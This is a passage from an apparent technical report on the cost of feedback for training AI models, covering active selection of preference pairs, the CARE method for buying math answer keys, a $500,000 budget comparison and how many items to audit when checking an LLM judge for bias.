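| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $5 per human label and one cent per model label, labeling 100,000 pairs with this method would cost $31,000 to $36,000 instead of $500,000, excluding computing costs. Besides choosing the pairs, the method repeats the human labels and filters out doubtful model labels. When Xu and colleagues left out those two steps, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on the chat data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

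The saving may be smaller with ordinary human labels. After all the chat data had been relabelled, the final reward model agreed with the reference labels on 91.8% of new pairs. Human raters in other studies agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the reference labels were probably unusually consistent.

The method also assumes that the judge's errors stand out. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will learn to do the same and will score those answers confidently, so the wrong labels will look reliable and nobody will check them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a small sample of the confident labels, but it makes up less than 0.1% of the data.

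Another approach is to buy labels for the pairs of outputs the reward model is least certain about. Liu and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that people prefer the first output. It also depends on how much the two outputs differ. For the same difference, a pair with p at 50% gives about five times as much information as a pair with p at 95% (0.25 against 0.0475).

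This rule relies on the reward model's own estimate of p, which may be confidently wrong. It can also direct spending towards questions on which people will always disagree. Liu and colleagues describe related methods that choose the rater as well as the pair. Many of these assume that a rater is equally reliable on every subject, which is unlikely for a doctor who also labels programming answers.

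Hybrid routing means choosing in advance which examples go to people. Lambert describes research in which the best results across a broad range of tasks, including some reasoning, came from sending a set of difficult examples to people and most of the rest to a model. The developer then needs a way to recognise difficult examples before anyone has labelled them. In a new subject, that may mean paying people to label a random sample first.

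Similar methods can save money on answer keys. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, consider mathematics problems whose answers the developer has to buy. Without a key, the developer can treat the most common answer among a model's attempts as correct. Training this way works at first, but it reinforces the model's mistakes and eventually makes the model worse.

Their method, CARE, buys the answers that would change training the most. It measures the change as the distance between the advantages that GRPO would assign with the true answer and those it would assign with the most common one. Suppose 10 of 16 attempts give 12, four give 15 and two give other answers. The distance works out as follows (arithmetic):

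| True answer | Distance | Effect of buying it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | None, since the common answer was right |
| 15 | 7.5 | Reverses the reward for 14 attempts |
| One that no attempt gave | 4.0 | Stops training from rewarding a wrong answer |

The true answer is unknown before the purchase, so small classifiers predict the distance from the attempts, including the model's internal numbers. Another classifier predicts whether the common answer is right. CARE keeps the common answers it trusts, buys the most valuable true ones and drops the remaining problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with 20% of the answers bought where the method allows it:

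| Answers used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None bought | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All bought | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Asking for answers where the model was unsure did little better than choosing at random, because a model can give the same wrong answer almost every time. CARE instead uses classifiers trained on the answers already collected, which may miss kinds of mistakes that those answers didn't reveal.

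CARE may lead mainly because the other methods kept training on every common answer they hadn't replaced, including wrong ones, rather than because it made better choices. Those methods improved when Wang and colleagues used only the bought answers for training. Even selecting by the true distance scored below CARE when the other common answers stayed in the data. A developer with a small budget should therefore try dropping doubtful problems before building classifiers.

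The experiment also used a dataset that already had answers, so each purchase was instant. With real experts, every training step would have to wait for them.

### A $500,000 example

Suppose a developer has $500,000 for feedback, not counting computing, and is considering two plans:

| Purchase | Comparisons only | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons at $5 | 100,000 ($500,000) | 30,000 ($150,000) |
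| Programming tasks with tests at $1,000 | None | 300 ($300,000) |
| Model labels at $0.01 | None | 5 million ($50,000) |

The prices are assumptions. The $5 is between the earlier estimates for a comparison of short summaries and a six-minute judgement, and the $1,000 is near the middle of the usual range for a purchased task.

The mixed plan has 70,000 fewer comparisons, but this may matter little. If Aouad and colleagues' formula holds, 30,000 comparisons bring 5.4% less gain than 100,000. In exchange, the mixed plan includes the tasks and the model labels.

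Whether the tasks are worth it depends mainly on what users ask for. If we ignore the model labels and assume that the tasks help only with similar requests, the extra gain on those requests has to exceed 5.4% divided by their share of all requests. In the table, 100% means the whole gain from 100,000 comparisons.

| Share of requests similar to the tasks | Extra gain needed on them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 107% |
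| 7.6%, the earlier narrow estimate for ChatGPT | 71% |
| 35%, the share of Claude.ai conversations linked to computing and mathematics | 15% |

A company that sells a programming assistant should probably choose the mixed plan. One that sells a general chat product would do better to leave out the 300 programming tasks and spend the $300,000 on comparisons and rubrics, because the tasks would have to work remarkably well to be worth including.

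Prices can also change the decision:

- **Tasks.** A $5 comparison covers two outputs, so it costs $2.50 per output. A $1,000 task has to score 400 attempts to match that. If people need $16 worth of time to judge each attempt, as with the computer-use agents, the task breaks even after 63. And if the developer can build tasks from GitHub for $163 each, as Fu and colleagues did, $300,000 pays for about 1,840 of them, which strengthens the mixed plan considerably.
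- **Comparisons.** At $1.55 each, the two plans would buy about 323,000 and 97,000 comparisons, and the mixed plan would still give up only about 5% of the gain. Very expensive comparisons matter more. Above $75 each, the mixed plan could afford fewer than 2,000, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance below that number. The developer would then have to move money from tasks to comparisons.
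- **Model labels.** At 0.16 cents each, the price in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 5 million labels would cost about $8,000. At 10 cents, perhaps because each one needs several web searches, they would use up the whole budget. Training a reward model on a smaller number would then make more sense.

The mixed plan includes no money for expert rubrics. Writing 1,000 at $76 each would cost as much as 15,200 comparisons, so a model would have to write most of the rubrics, with people reviewing a sample.

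The developer should also divide the 30,000 comparisons into rounds. If selecting pairs works as well as it did for Xu and colleagues, 7,000 human labels are enough for a set of 100,000 pairs. The developer could then pay for four rounds, each on outputs from the latest model, and have 2,000 labels left to audit the judge.

### How many items to audit

The number of items needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is:

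n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

If the judge agrees with people about 80% of the time, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.03² = 683 items, which cost $3,415 at $5 each. With 96 items, the margin is 8 points. These margins apply to the agreement rate across all tasks, so a developer who wants a 3-point margin for medical questions alone needs about 683 medical items.

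The items have to be drawn at random from everything the judge has scored. The pairs that went to people in the fourth step are unsuitable because the developer chose them as likely mistakes. Each new version of the model also needs a new sample.

An 80% agreement rate is hard to interpret on its own because people also disagree with each other. Having a second person mark the same 683 items would double the cost to $6,830, but it would show how often two people agree, for comparison with the judge's 80%.

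The disagreements can also reveal a bias. At 80% agreement, the sample contains about 137 disagreements. If the judge is no more biased toward long answers than people are, it should have picked the longer output in about half of them, or between 57 and 80 allowing for chance. If it picked the longer one in 100, the developer should correct the judge before buying more of its labels. The same count can test for bias toward outputs from the judge's own model family, or toward whichever output came first.
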